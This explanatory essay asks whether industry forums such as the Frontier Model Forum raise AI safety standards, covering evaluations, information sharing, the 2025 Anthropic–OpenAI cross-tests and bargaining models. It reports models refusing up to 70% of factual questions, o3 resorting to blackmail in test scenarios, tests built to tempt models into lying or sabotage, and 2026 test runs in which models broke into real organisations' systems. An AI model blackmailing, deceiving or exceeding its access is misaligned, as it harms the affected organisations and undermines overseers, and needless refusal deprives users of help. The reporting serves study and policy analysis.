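# Can industry-led forums for sharing AI model evaluations raise safety standards, or do they only write down what developers already do?

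## What the forums are and what would count as raising standards

Industry forums for AI safety are bodies that AI developers fund and govern to share information about the risks of their models and write common guidance on managing those risks. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Its members are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of their joint work concerns dangerous-capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers have had wide freedom in how they run these tests and how they respond to the results. A forum's guidance could narrow that freedom, or it could describe what the companies were already doing.

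### How a test result leads to a safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum calls these tests "frontier capability assessments". According to its homepage, they look for advanced cyber threats, some kinds of autonomous behaviour, and capabilities that could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A developer that wants to know whether a new model would help a person with little laboratory training grow a dangerous virus could recruit two similar groups of novices and give both a harmless stand-in task, such as growing a benign microbe that needs the same techniques. One group would use only the internet, and the other would use the internet and the model. If the second group does much better, the difference is the model's "uplift". Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, listed studies of this type alongside automated benchmarks, expert-led exercises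 and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a system) when he testified to a US House subcommittee about cyber risks (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

To decide how to respond to a measured uplift, a developer needs a frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards follow if it finds them. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarises the forum's account of the usual parts: identifying the risks, setting capability thresholds, matching safeguards to them, and making someone in the organisation accountable. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, that triggers further safeguards. In the virus example, the developer might set the threshold at substantial help to a novice in producing a known pathogen. If the model gives the novices that much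 help, the developer might filter out the relevant answers, guard the model's files more closely against theft, or hold back the release.

The developer has discretion at every step. It picks the novices, the stand-in task, the amount of uplift that counts as substantial and the safeguard that counts as enough. A shared standard could settle any of these. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a document on biosafety thresholds, which its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) presents as reflecting an emerging industry consensus on one core threshold. According to the report, a model beyond that threshold "may require" further assessment or stronger safeguards, wording that still leaves much to the developer.

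### The Frontier Model Forum

The founding announcement of 26 July (Anthropic, 2023) set out four objectives. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* lists them as advancing safety research, identifying best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and others, and supporting applications of AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* no longer includes the last of these and now lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to facilitate information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry. The focus is on large risks to public safety, chiefly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks.

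Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, according to its *Updates*. Meserole named the same six members in June 2026. The list leaves out some important developers, including xAI and every Chinese company, so even a standard that all six members follow would not cover every frontier developer.

The forum has also broadened its membership criteria. The founders defined frontier models as ones that exceed the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that would exclude every model already on the market. The current definition covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. The forum says it chose the broader wording to bring in more companies with something to contribute.

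Members' fees pay for the organisation. In the year to June 2024 it took in $2.0 million in dues and spent $1.03 million, according to its US tax return, as republished on the site Siviq. It was very small, having hired its executive director in October 2023 and its first other employee the following March. A separate AI Safety Fund supports outside researchers, mostly to develop new evaluations. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) put the initial commitment at more than $10 million, from the four founders and philanthropic donors, and predicted that the funding would help raise safety and security standards.

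Members also control the Frontier Model Forum. Each voting member appoints one director, and the directors in that first year included Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs. The founders had promised an advisory board with a range of outside perspectives. OpenAI repeated the promise in October 2023, and in September 2024 the forum still described a global advisory board as a future plan. Two years later, its description of its governance mentioned only the executive director and the operating board of members' representatives. The published structure gives outsiders no vote, though they may well influence the forum's work through workshops and consultations.

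Whether this makes the forum a lobby is disputed. Its legal form is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations, and at the launch Confino (2023) called it a trade organisation and perhaps the first true AI lobby, in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be...*. The forum has a policy against lobbying. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures, but he then recommended that policymakers build on existing information-sharing channels rather than create entirely new ones. That is at least policy advice, and it favours arrangements like those the forum runs.

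### Conditions of entry, and what happens afterwards

A company cannot simply pay to join. Under the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* it must:

- give evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale;
- acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks;
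- give evidence of safety reviews throughout a model's life that could delay or suspend its deployment;
- give evidence that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties;
- commit to taking part in the forum's activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years.

These conditions require a company to have a process, and the one about delaying deployment would exclude a company whose reviews could never delay a release. But they don't specify how demanding the process must be or how much uplift should stop a release.

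The forum's public descriptions of its membership and governance mention no right to inspect a member's evaluations after admission, no later check that a member still meets the entry criteria, and no penalty for one that does not. Its bylaws may allow expulsion, as those of many associations do. In its first year, the forum did not have the staff to audit anyone. Meserole describes the members' information-sharing agreement as voluntary.

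This separates the forum from a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that sets and enforces rules for its own industry, sometimes under a government agency's supervision. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may be creating a body closer to that type. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies plan a new standards body without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that it would reportedly be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. Other alliances have different purposes, such as the 37-company group described in Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*, which builds open-source security tools.

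### The sceptic's argument and the optimist's

Doubts about the forum are as old as the forum. Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* called it "mostly symbolic" at the launch, because no government could enforce its rules with fines or prosecutions. That is a complaint about enforcement. There is a deeper complaint about content, which would apply even if every member kept its word:

1. The members write the text and control the body that publishes it.
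2. Each member can refuse a text it dislikes, or leave.
3. Stricter rules cost money and time, and a developer that delays a release may lose ground to its rivals.
4. No member will take on a cost that it can avoid by refusing.

So the text settles on what every member already does.

The first premise roughly describes the forum's governance. On the second, the public documents do not give the board's voting rule, so a formal veto is an assumption, and the three-year funding commitment makes it harder to leave. But a member that loses a vote on voluntary guidance can ignore the guidance, which has much the same effect as vetoing it or leaving. The third premise is plausible for many rules and false for some. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Frontier Model Forum argued that safer frontier AI is also more useful, and where that is true, a stricter practice may benefit the developer overall.

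The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which fails whenever refusing a standard has its own disadvantages for a company. One such disadvantage comes from a government backstop, a credible prospect that the state will act if self-regulation fails. A company may then prefer a strict standard that it helped to write over a stricter law that it did not. The premise can also fail if a member gains more from binding its rivals than it loses by binding itself.

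The optimists' first argument is that developers know things outsiders don't. Developers have the models before anyone else does, the unpublished test results, and the engineers who know which safeguards failed in practice. An outsider who writes a standard without access to these risks asking for tests that measure nothing useful. The founders used this argument in their announcement, which promised to draw on the members' technical and operational expertise. Makanju added that companies working on the most powerful models needed to "align on common ground", and that the forum was well placed to act quickly.

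Developers' expertise would make their standard well informed, but they could use the same expertise just to describe what they already do. The case for higher standards therefore also depends on competition. Suppose two developers would each be willing to spend an extra month testing a model for biological uplift, but neither does because each fears that the other would use the month to release first. If both commit to the extra month through a shared standard, neither has to fear falling behind the other, and both do testing that neither would have done alone.

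This works only if each developer believes that the other will keep to the bargain and that no third company outside it will take their customers. The forum has no audit power and an incomplete membership, so it is not well equipped to assure them of either. The sceptic's position also has a weakness, since it depends on companies having no reason to agree to more than they do now. One can check, at least in principle, which side is right about a particular standard.

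### Three outcomes and a test

The test of whether a forum raises standards is to compare what its standard requires with what each member did before adopting it. If the standard requires only what every member already did, it is codification. If it requires the weaker members to change but nothing new of the strongest, it is levelling up. If it requires every member, including the strongest, to do more than before, it raises the best practice.

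For a single measurable requirement the definitions are easy to state exactly. Let $p_i$ be the prior practice of member $i$ and let $s$ be the level the standard requires, with higher numbers meaning stricter practice. Then:

- codification: $s \le \min_i p_i$
- levelling up: $\min_i p_i < s \le \max_i p_i$
- raising the best practice: $s > \max_i p_i$

Suppose three developers give a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests models or checks safety practices) access to each new model before release. Developer A allows four weeks, B two weeks and C one.

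| The standard requires | Who has to change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Nobody | Codification |
| Three weeks | B and C | Levelling up |
| Six weeks | A, B and C | Raising the best practice |

Sceptics expect the outcome in the first row, while optimists expect the one in the second or third. The second and third should be kept separate. A forum that brings C up to A's level has done something worthwhile, but A's level is also inadequate if four weeks is too short to find the danger.

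Real standards are messier than the table. They contain many requirements, and one document can codify on testing while it levels up on security, so each clause has to be compared separately. If a clause requires only "appropriate" access, C can call one week appropriate, and the clause is codification however ambitious it sounds. The result also depends on the date chosen for the comparison. Members may adjust their practice while they draft, and a comparison with their practice on the day of adoption would miss that change. A comparison with their practice at the start of drafting would catch it, but would also credit the standard with improvements that the members would have made anyway. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies publish about their practice, which may make it look better than it is. The test also classifies only the text, so a six-week rule that everyone breaks would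 still count as exceeding the best practice, even though it has not raised standards in practice.

The forum's entry criteria offer a small test of whether it raises standards. A company must have published guidelines and safety reviews in place when it applies, and Amazon and Meta had to show a track record of building safeguards into development. If either company wrote new policies to qualify, the criteria raised its standards; otherwise, they only selected companies that already met them. The announcement of their admission does not show which happened.

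The forum has described its work both as creating new practices and as recording existing ones. Meserole told Congress that it had "pioneered novel risk management practices and standards", which would be more than codification if the practices were new to its members too. On its homepage, the forum describes its report on capability assessments as "a snapshot of current practices", which is almost what codification means.

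Codification can still be useful. When the forum began, its members had no shared vocabulary, and one of its first products was a common definition of red-teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. Without such a definition, two developers could both report that they had red-teamed a model when one had paid specialists to test it for a month and the other had asked a few employees to try it for an afternoon. A shared definition gives readers grounds to ask which of these happened, though it does not make the second developer work harder.

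An agreed text helps outside auditors more. When a company skips a test that the text calls for, an auditor can point out that the company itself endorsed the practice, rather than offering only a professional opinion that the test was a good idea. A written baseline also makes it easier to notice when a member later drops a test, because the change departs from a public document. A text that changes nothing for the six members may still require major changes at a newer company that has never run a biological evaluation. These benefits depend on wording precise enough to show when a company has fallen short, and a description of current practice may lack that precision.

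## What rival developers tell each other about their evaluations

Before developers can agree on how hard to test for a danger, they need some idea of what the others have found. One company may discover that simply rewording a request gets past a safeguard that all of them use. If it doesn't tell the others, they will keep trusting the safeguard, and any standard they write together will have the same gap. The Frontier Model Forum opened a private channel for such findings in March 2025. Developers have also learned about each other's testing in public, from an exchange of tests in 2025 and a series of accidents in 2026, and there is a much fuller record of those episodes than of the private channel.

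### The agreement of March 2025

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from frontier models. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the firms' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. The forum had already tried the idea with published material, helping to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic described several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and when OpenAI published its threat reports.

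The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or tampering with training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who is behind them and the technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, cyberattacks or autonomous action.

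The result of a dangerous-capability evaluation belongs in the third category. A developer that measures substantial biological uplift from a new model can tell the other members or say nothing.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving evaluations, strengthening safeguards and writing internal safety policies. The published list does not require recipients to act on a warning.

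In this first stage, only the six member companies receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum's page on the subject, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three public documents: the announcement, a progress update and the brief with the permitted uses. It does not list the text of the agreement. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since working jailbreaks would help anyone who wanted to misuse a model, but that is no reason to withhold the number of jailbreaks the members exchanged.

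### What the members report having shared

In February 2026, almost a year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum published a progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The forum reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership.

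The work on dual-use prompts is the clearest link between sharing evaluations and safety standards. If a member runs a common dataset and finds that its model answers questions other members' models refuse, it learns where its safeguards are looser than theirs, which it could not have learned alone.

The update does not give the number of items shared or name the firms that supplied them. It gives no example of a member redesigning an evaluation or delaying a release because of something a rival told it. Three months later the Frontier Model Forum wrote of "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", again without describing one. The examples of sharing all concern attacks and defences, so an outsider cannot tell how often members exchange the results of capability tests.

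The claimed improvements may well be real, but they count as levelling up only if at least one member changed its practice after hearing from another. The forum could report such a case anonymously.

### Why developers share some findings and withhold others

Jailbreaks are fairly easy to share. Suppose developer A finds one that also works on the models of B and C. Once A has fixed its own model, it loses little by telling the others, and it can expect them to share their findings in return. A also has a reason to want B's model fixed, because a disaster involving one company's model could lead to public anger and new laws that affect them all.

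Capability results are more sensitive. If a developer reports that its unreleased model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its rivals learn how strong the model is and perhaps that a launch is near. They might hurry in response. An account of the developer's mistakes is riskier still, since it could end up in a lawsuit or a regulator's file.

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argued that sharing quickly loses its value when participants expect it to bring penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. It recommended that taking part in an exchange should not trigger a legal duty to report, and it assigned near-misses and other minor incidents mainly to voluntary channels. In slides with the same title, prepared for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST two days later, the forum said it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Keeping the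 forum separate from mandatory reporting makes it safer for companies to share, but it also lets a company decide whether to disclose its own embarrassing near-miss, even though that company has the most reason to keep it quiet.

Members have shared information more readily where their commercial interests coincide. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were using the forum to exchange information about adversarial distillation. In adversarial distillation, a developer sends a rival's model a large number of chosen prompts and trains its own model on the answers without permission.

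One reason to stop this is safety. Six weeks before the news, the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warned that a copy can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safeguards. The brief also noted that copying is hard to detect because each technique has innocent uses. Pooling data could help, because a pattern of requests that looks harmless to one company may look less so when three companies see it.

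The commercial argument is at least as strong. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, pointed out that many of the Chinese models allegedly trained this way are free or cheaper than their American competitors. Each of the three companies therefore stood to protect its own revenue by sharing, even if antitrust law made them cautious about how much to share. The case is good evidence that fierce rivals can use the forum to share sensitive information when all of them gain, but weak evidence that they would share findings that harm the company sharing them. Catching copiers also does not require any member to test its own models more thoroughly.

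### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The most detailed exchange on record was between Anthropic and OpenAI. In June and early July 2025 they ran their in-house tests on each other's public models, and on 27 August each published its findings. The tests mostly concerned alignment, meaning whether a model tends to deceive people, flatter them or help malicious users. They were not a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations and included no uplift studies.

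Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's developer API, and each relaxed some of its own external filters for the tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which one Claude model played the user in thousands of invented situations and another scored the replies. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. OpenAI's o3 often did as well as Anthropic's best public models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with harmful requests. In a separate set of fictional scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had altered those scenarios to suit the two models, so the figures can't be compared with its results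 for other models.

OpenAI (2025) found that both Claude models matched o3's perfect score on a test of guarding a secret password. On tests of factual accuracy without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept false statements rare but made them less useful. OpenAI also ran each model 100 times in each of 13 simulated environments designed to tempt it into lying or sabotage. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of such behaviour, but there was almost no difference between the two companies' models overall.

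Neither company thought the results supported an exact ranking. Anthropic's researchers gave the models software tools in a format built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI had designed most of its temptation scenarios around its own smaller models. On one jailbreak test, the Claude models seemed slightly weaker than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read the failures and attributed most of the gap to the automatic grader's mistakes.

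These flaws are useful to anyone writing a standard. A rule that requires only "test for jailbreaks" would let two developers report scores that differ because their graders differ. OpenAI concluded that more standard testing software would make later rounds easier.

It is harder to show that either company changed its practice. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the work had helped them improve their tools and find many ways to improve their evaluations further. They also reported that the newer Claude Opus 4.1 resisted misuse much better than Opus 4, but did not attribute this to OpenAI's results. OpenAI pointed to similar gains in GPT-5, which it launched in early August, only weeks after the testing ended. OpenAI also said that Anthropic's findings largely matched the research priorities OpenAI already had. Neither report identifies a safeguard or release decision that changed because of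 the other company's tests.

Neither report set a date for a second round. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called for more testing between rivals in an interview with Zeff (2025), *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. But Anthropic's researchers expected such close coordination to remain "a small part" of their safety evaluations because it takes so much organising, and thought that publishing test materials would scale better. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a digest of a trade-press article. The digest does not connect the dispute with the test results.

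Elon Musk, whose company xAI is not a member of the forum, has proposed making such tests a regular step before release. In July 2026 he suggested that the leading developers hold a call every few weeks about safety and security problems, as quoted in Webull's *Elon Musk's Pitch for AI Firms To Peer Review Each Other's Models*. By September he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies to let competitors test their models before launch and raise the alarm about anything worrying. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reported that he admitted the method might be imperfect and complained that xAI's rivals had not accepted it.

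This would go well beyond the 2025 exercise, which covered two companies and models already on sale. A competitor has a motive to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them, and early access would show it what a rival is about to release. Companies that test each other repeatedly might also learn to test less strictly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested two days earlier that third-party evaluators work inside each developer instead and check its safety practices. That would avoid giving a competitor access to an unreleased model. Under either plan, someone would still have to decide what to do when a tester reports a serious concern.

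### The test accidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are a way to check whether one company's warning reached another in time to be useful. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) gives most of the early dates.

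| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents takes place, and the company does not notice |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models reached the internet during a test and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 23 July | Anthropic, which has begun to review its own tests, finds suspicious records and halts its cyber evaluations |
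| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular, the contractor involved, and affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings and urges other developers to carry out similar reviews |
| 5 August | Meta discloses an incident in a test run by Irregular |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account |

The incidents at the three companies did not all have the same cause. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that configuration errors left test environments at Anthropic and Meta connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's system got out by exploiting an unknown flaw. Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) and *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking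 incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) also connect Irregular with an OpenAI incident.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, and within three days it had found incidents that it had missed since April. Anthropic then promised closer monitoring of test records and stricter checks on contractors' infrastructure. It also widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations that had reached the open internet, all built by the same partner (Stan, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, September 2026). This is the best example in the public record of one developer's experience leading another to do more than before. However, OpenAI's disclosure was public, and it came after the damage.

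It may also have passed from Anthropic to Meta, but this is less certain. Meta's disclosure came six days after Anthropic's appeal to other developers, but the published accounts do not establish that the appeal led to the discovery. Irregular had known since 27 July and could have told its other clients directly. When Martin asked whether more clients had the same problem, the firm declined to go into details. Its August account also gave no total number of incidents, and The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that security researchers criticized the omission.

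No published account shows a warning passing through the forum, but the exchanges are confidential and members may have spoken privately in July. It is also unclear whether the agreement covers a contractor's misconfigured test environment, because its three categories concern flaws in models, threats to models and what models can do. However, a model that breaks into a real company has clearly shown a capability of concern.

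Anthropic also had no warning to give from April to late July, because it did not know what had happened. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them." Members can share only what they have noticed, so a sharing agreement depends on how carefully they inspect their own tests.

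### A warning without a duty to act

The events of July suggest what a faster private channel could achieve. If a developer told the other members about a leaking test environment on the day it found one, they could check their own before the next run. Over time, members could learn from each other's test methods, and a company that discovered the other five ran a check it had skipped might feel obliged to add it. This could bring weaker members closer to the strongest, and could even improve on the best current practice when a finding shows that nobody's tests were good enough.

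But suppose A sends such a warning to B and C. B inspects its test environments the same afternoon. C works out that an inspection would delay a launch by two weeks, and goes ahead without one. If the voluntary agreement lets members use shared information but doesn't require them to, C has broken no rule. Because the warning was confidential, C's customers and regulators may never learn that C received it.

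A modest duty to act might require each recipient to check for the reported problem within a fixed time and tell the other members what it found and changed. The forum could then publish the totals without exposing anyone's secrets. But each warning would create work for the recipients and a record that a court might later read. Protecting the sender from liability would only partly help, because in a group of six every sender is also a recipient, and members who dislike the duty can avoid it by agreeing to share less.

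## Why agreement among rivals settles near existing practice, and when it does not

Members of a forum would bargain over a duty to act on warnings as they would over any other clause of a shared standard. Economists and political scientists have modelled such bargaining for decades, mostly among countries negotiating treaties and firms choosing technical standards. Their models make the sceptic's argument more precise, but also show when rivals agree to do more than before.

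### Five developers and one rule

In an invented case, five developers, A to E, test each new model for 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 weeks respectively before release, and are negotiating a minimum testing period. Each would accept a minimum up to two weeks longer than its current testing period if the others had to observe it too. So A would accept at most 4 weeks, B 5, C 6, D 8 and E 10.

| Who decides | Minimum | Who has to change | Testing added in total |
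|---|---|---|---|
| All five, unanimously | 4 weeks | A and B | 3 weeks |
| A majority of the five, if A and B stay | 6 weeks | A, B and C | 9 weeks |
| D and E alone | 8 weeks | D | 2 weeks |

If every developer must agree, A can refuse anything above 4 weeks, so only the two weakest developers have to change what they do. A majority can set 6 weeks over the objections of A and B. If those two then leave, the only gain left is C's two extra weeks, and C may drop those because it agreed on condition that its rivals would wait too. D and E can reach 8 weeks in a club of their own, but only if they worry mainly about each other and not about the three companies that can still release early.

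All three results are levelling up, and none exceeds the 8 weeks that E was already doing. But if D and E would each accept three extra weeks, D's limit and the club's minimum both rise to 9 weeks. E then has to do more than before, so the rule raises the best practice.

The general condition is short. Let $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ be the weakest and strongest practice in a group, and let $e$ be the extra effort that each member would accept. A unanimous group can agree on $p_{\min} + e$, which exceeds the best existing practice only if

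$$e > p_{\max} - p_{\min}.$$

The gap on the right is six weeks for all five developers together and two weeks for D and E alone. The sceptic predicts pure codification, which is the case where $e$ is zero.

The example resembles a model of treaties that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom published in 1998 and Gilligan (2004) restates in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* Eleven states vote on a shared pollution limit, and the limit that the middle state prefers wins. If only the five cleanest states join, the middle state among them is cleaner, so the limit is tighter. Gilligan noticed that the cleanest members may then pollute more than before and still comply. Similarly, E could halve its testing and still meet a 4-week minimum. The rule doesn't require that cut, but a manager who wants an earlier launch could cite the industry standard to justify it.

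Gilligan's main point is that wide membership conflicts with a demanding rule because everyone must follow the same rule. Rules can instead vary by member, as in the Kyoto Protocol, which set different emissions limits for different countries. If each of the five developers added two weeks to its own practice, they would test for 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 weeks, or ten more weeks in total. E would then test for longer than the old maximum, and no one would be outvoted.

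This has two problems. First, E may refuse to test for ten weeks while A stops at four. Second, if targets depend on past practice, a developer that expects negotiations has a reason to do little beforehand. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) describes the second problem in climate treaties, where a country that has already invested in clean energy tends to get a smaller emissions allowance than one that has not.

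### Delay, and the clause that ends it

The five developers disagreed only about an amount, but real committees also disagree about methods. One developer may measure biological risk through trials with human novices and another through automated tests. Each has already paid for its own method and wants it to become the standard, but both would prefer the other's method to no standard.

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models such a dispute as a war of attrition, in which both sides hold out until one gives in. Each side knows the quality of its own proposal but not of the other's. When one side concedes, the winner gets a share $W$ of the value of the chosen proposal and the loser gets a smaller share $L$. The strength of the vested interest is $v = (W-L)/L$.

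The side with the better proposal has more to gain by waiting, so the other side concedes first and the committee adopts the better proposal. But the wait may be long, and the standard loses value in the meantime. If qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Farrell and Simcoe's formula implies that a fraction $(1-q^2)^v$ of the standard's value remains when a side with a proposal of quality $q$ concedes, where $v$ is the gap between the winner's and loser's shares divided by the loser's share. Suppose the weaker of two good proposals has quality 0.8. If the winner's share is twice the loser's, 36% of the value remains after the wait. If the winner's share is only 10% larger, about 90% remains.

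The International Electrotechnical Commission's standards took an average of 87 months to develop, according to its 1991 annual report, which Farrell and Simcoe cite. The commission later sped up, but if a rule about testing frontier models took even a third of that time, developers would replace the models it was written for before it was finished.

This model shows why members would give up a good deal to end a dispute early, and a lenient rule is one concession they could make. It can't show that committees choose lenient rules, because its two proposals differ in quality rather than strictness. Farrell and Simcoe assume that no compromise is possible, but they note that many real standards include options specific to particular vendors. In a testing standard, that would be a clause letting every developer keep its own method, which would end the dispute at once without requiring anyone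 to change.

They also suggest better ways to end the waiting. A neutral participant can be given the deciding vote, even if that participant cannot tell which proposal is better. Or a government agency can set a deadline, promising to adopt whatever the industry agrees on by then and to choose for itself if there is no agreement. The members would do best to accept such an arrangement before they know how strong their own proposals are, since a side with a strong proposal will prefer to keep waiting.

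### Choosing a friendly rule-maker

If one standards body is too demanding, developers may be able to turn to another or set up their own. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, study a company that needs an outside body to endorse its product. A tougher body is less likely to approve the product, but its approval persuades more users.

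A company chooses between bodies based on how much persuading its users need. Suppose a lenient body approves 90% of models and a tough one approves 50%. An unknown developer might win 20% of potential customers with the lenient endorsement and 60% with the tough one. After allowing for the chance of rejection, it can expect 18% from the lenient body and 30% from the tough one, so it chooses the tough one. A famous developer might win 70% and 80%, so it can expect 63% and 40% and chooses the lenient body. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the pattern Lerner and Tirole describe, in which companies with more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users.

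That is discouraging for a forum of frontier developers, whose products many customers already want. Leniency has a limit, because an endorsement is worthless if nobody believes it. In the model in *Certifying New Technologies*, a standards body certifies effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests.

But users' doubts only protect against dangers that users care about. A bank that licenses a model will want to know whether it leaks client data. It has much less reason to ask whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, expected companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers.

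### Breadth, depth and free riding

A developer outside a strict agreement can benefit from its members' caution without sharing the burden. This free riding limits how many companies a strict agreement can include.

Harstad derives the limit for climate treaties, and the calculation can be restated for testing. Suppose each unit of extra safety effort by one developer raises every other developer's payoff by 1, perhaps because it lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt them all. A developer that makes extra effort $x$ lowers its own payoff by $x^2/2$. Developers outside the agreement make no extra effort. The $m$ members each make the effort that is best for them as a group, which is $m-1$.

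With three members, each makes an effort of 2. Each gains 4 from the other two and loses 2 to its own effort, for a net gain of 2. If one quit, the remaining two would cut their effort to 1 each, and the quitter would still gain 2 without making any effort, so no member has a reason to leave. With four members, each makes an effort of 3, gains 9 from the others and loses 4.5 to its own effort, for a net gain of 4.5. A member that quit would gain 6, because the remaining three would each make an effort of 2. One member therefore leaves, and the agreement shrinks back to three.

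The number three depends on the assumptions, so this is a weaker argument for small groups than it looks. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998), three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while on others 200 would count as a small number. Competition between developers also makes leaving more attractive than in the climate case, because an outsider can take the members' customers. A forum can offset some of this by reserving benefits for members, such as warnings about jailbreaks.

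A less ambitious agreement may even do better. If the members in Harstad's model count the benefits to one another at only half their value when they set the terms, five can stay together instead of three. Each still makes an effort of 2, but ends up with 6 instead of 2 because four others contribute instead of two. Harstad finds that lowering ambition in this way helps when there are many potential members and few who would join on any terms. Barrett (2002), in *Consensus Treaties*, reached a related conclusion about treaties whose terms are designed so that every country joins. Under a somewhat weaker idea of rational behaviour than usual, a "broad but shallow" treaty will often do better than a "narrow but deep" one.

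If each of the five developers would accept three extra weeks of testing, a club of D and E could agree on a record 9-week minimum, which would add four weeks of testing across the industry. An agreement among all five would set the minimum at only 5 weeks but add six weeks in total. The broader agreement is better if the main danger is a poorly tested model from A. If 8 weeks is too short to find the danger in anyone's model, the broader agreement leaves every developer below what is needed, while the club at least moves D and E past 8 weeks.

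### Why good compliance can be a bad sign

A member that wants to free-ride can stay in the agreement and break the rule, and the temptation to do so grows as the rule gets stricter.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) model this with two countries whose tariffs stand at 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Larger cuts need longer retaliation, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. Under the paper's assumptions, even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

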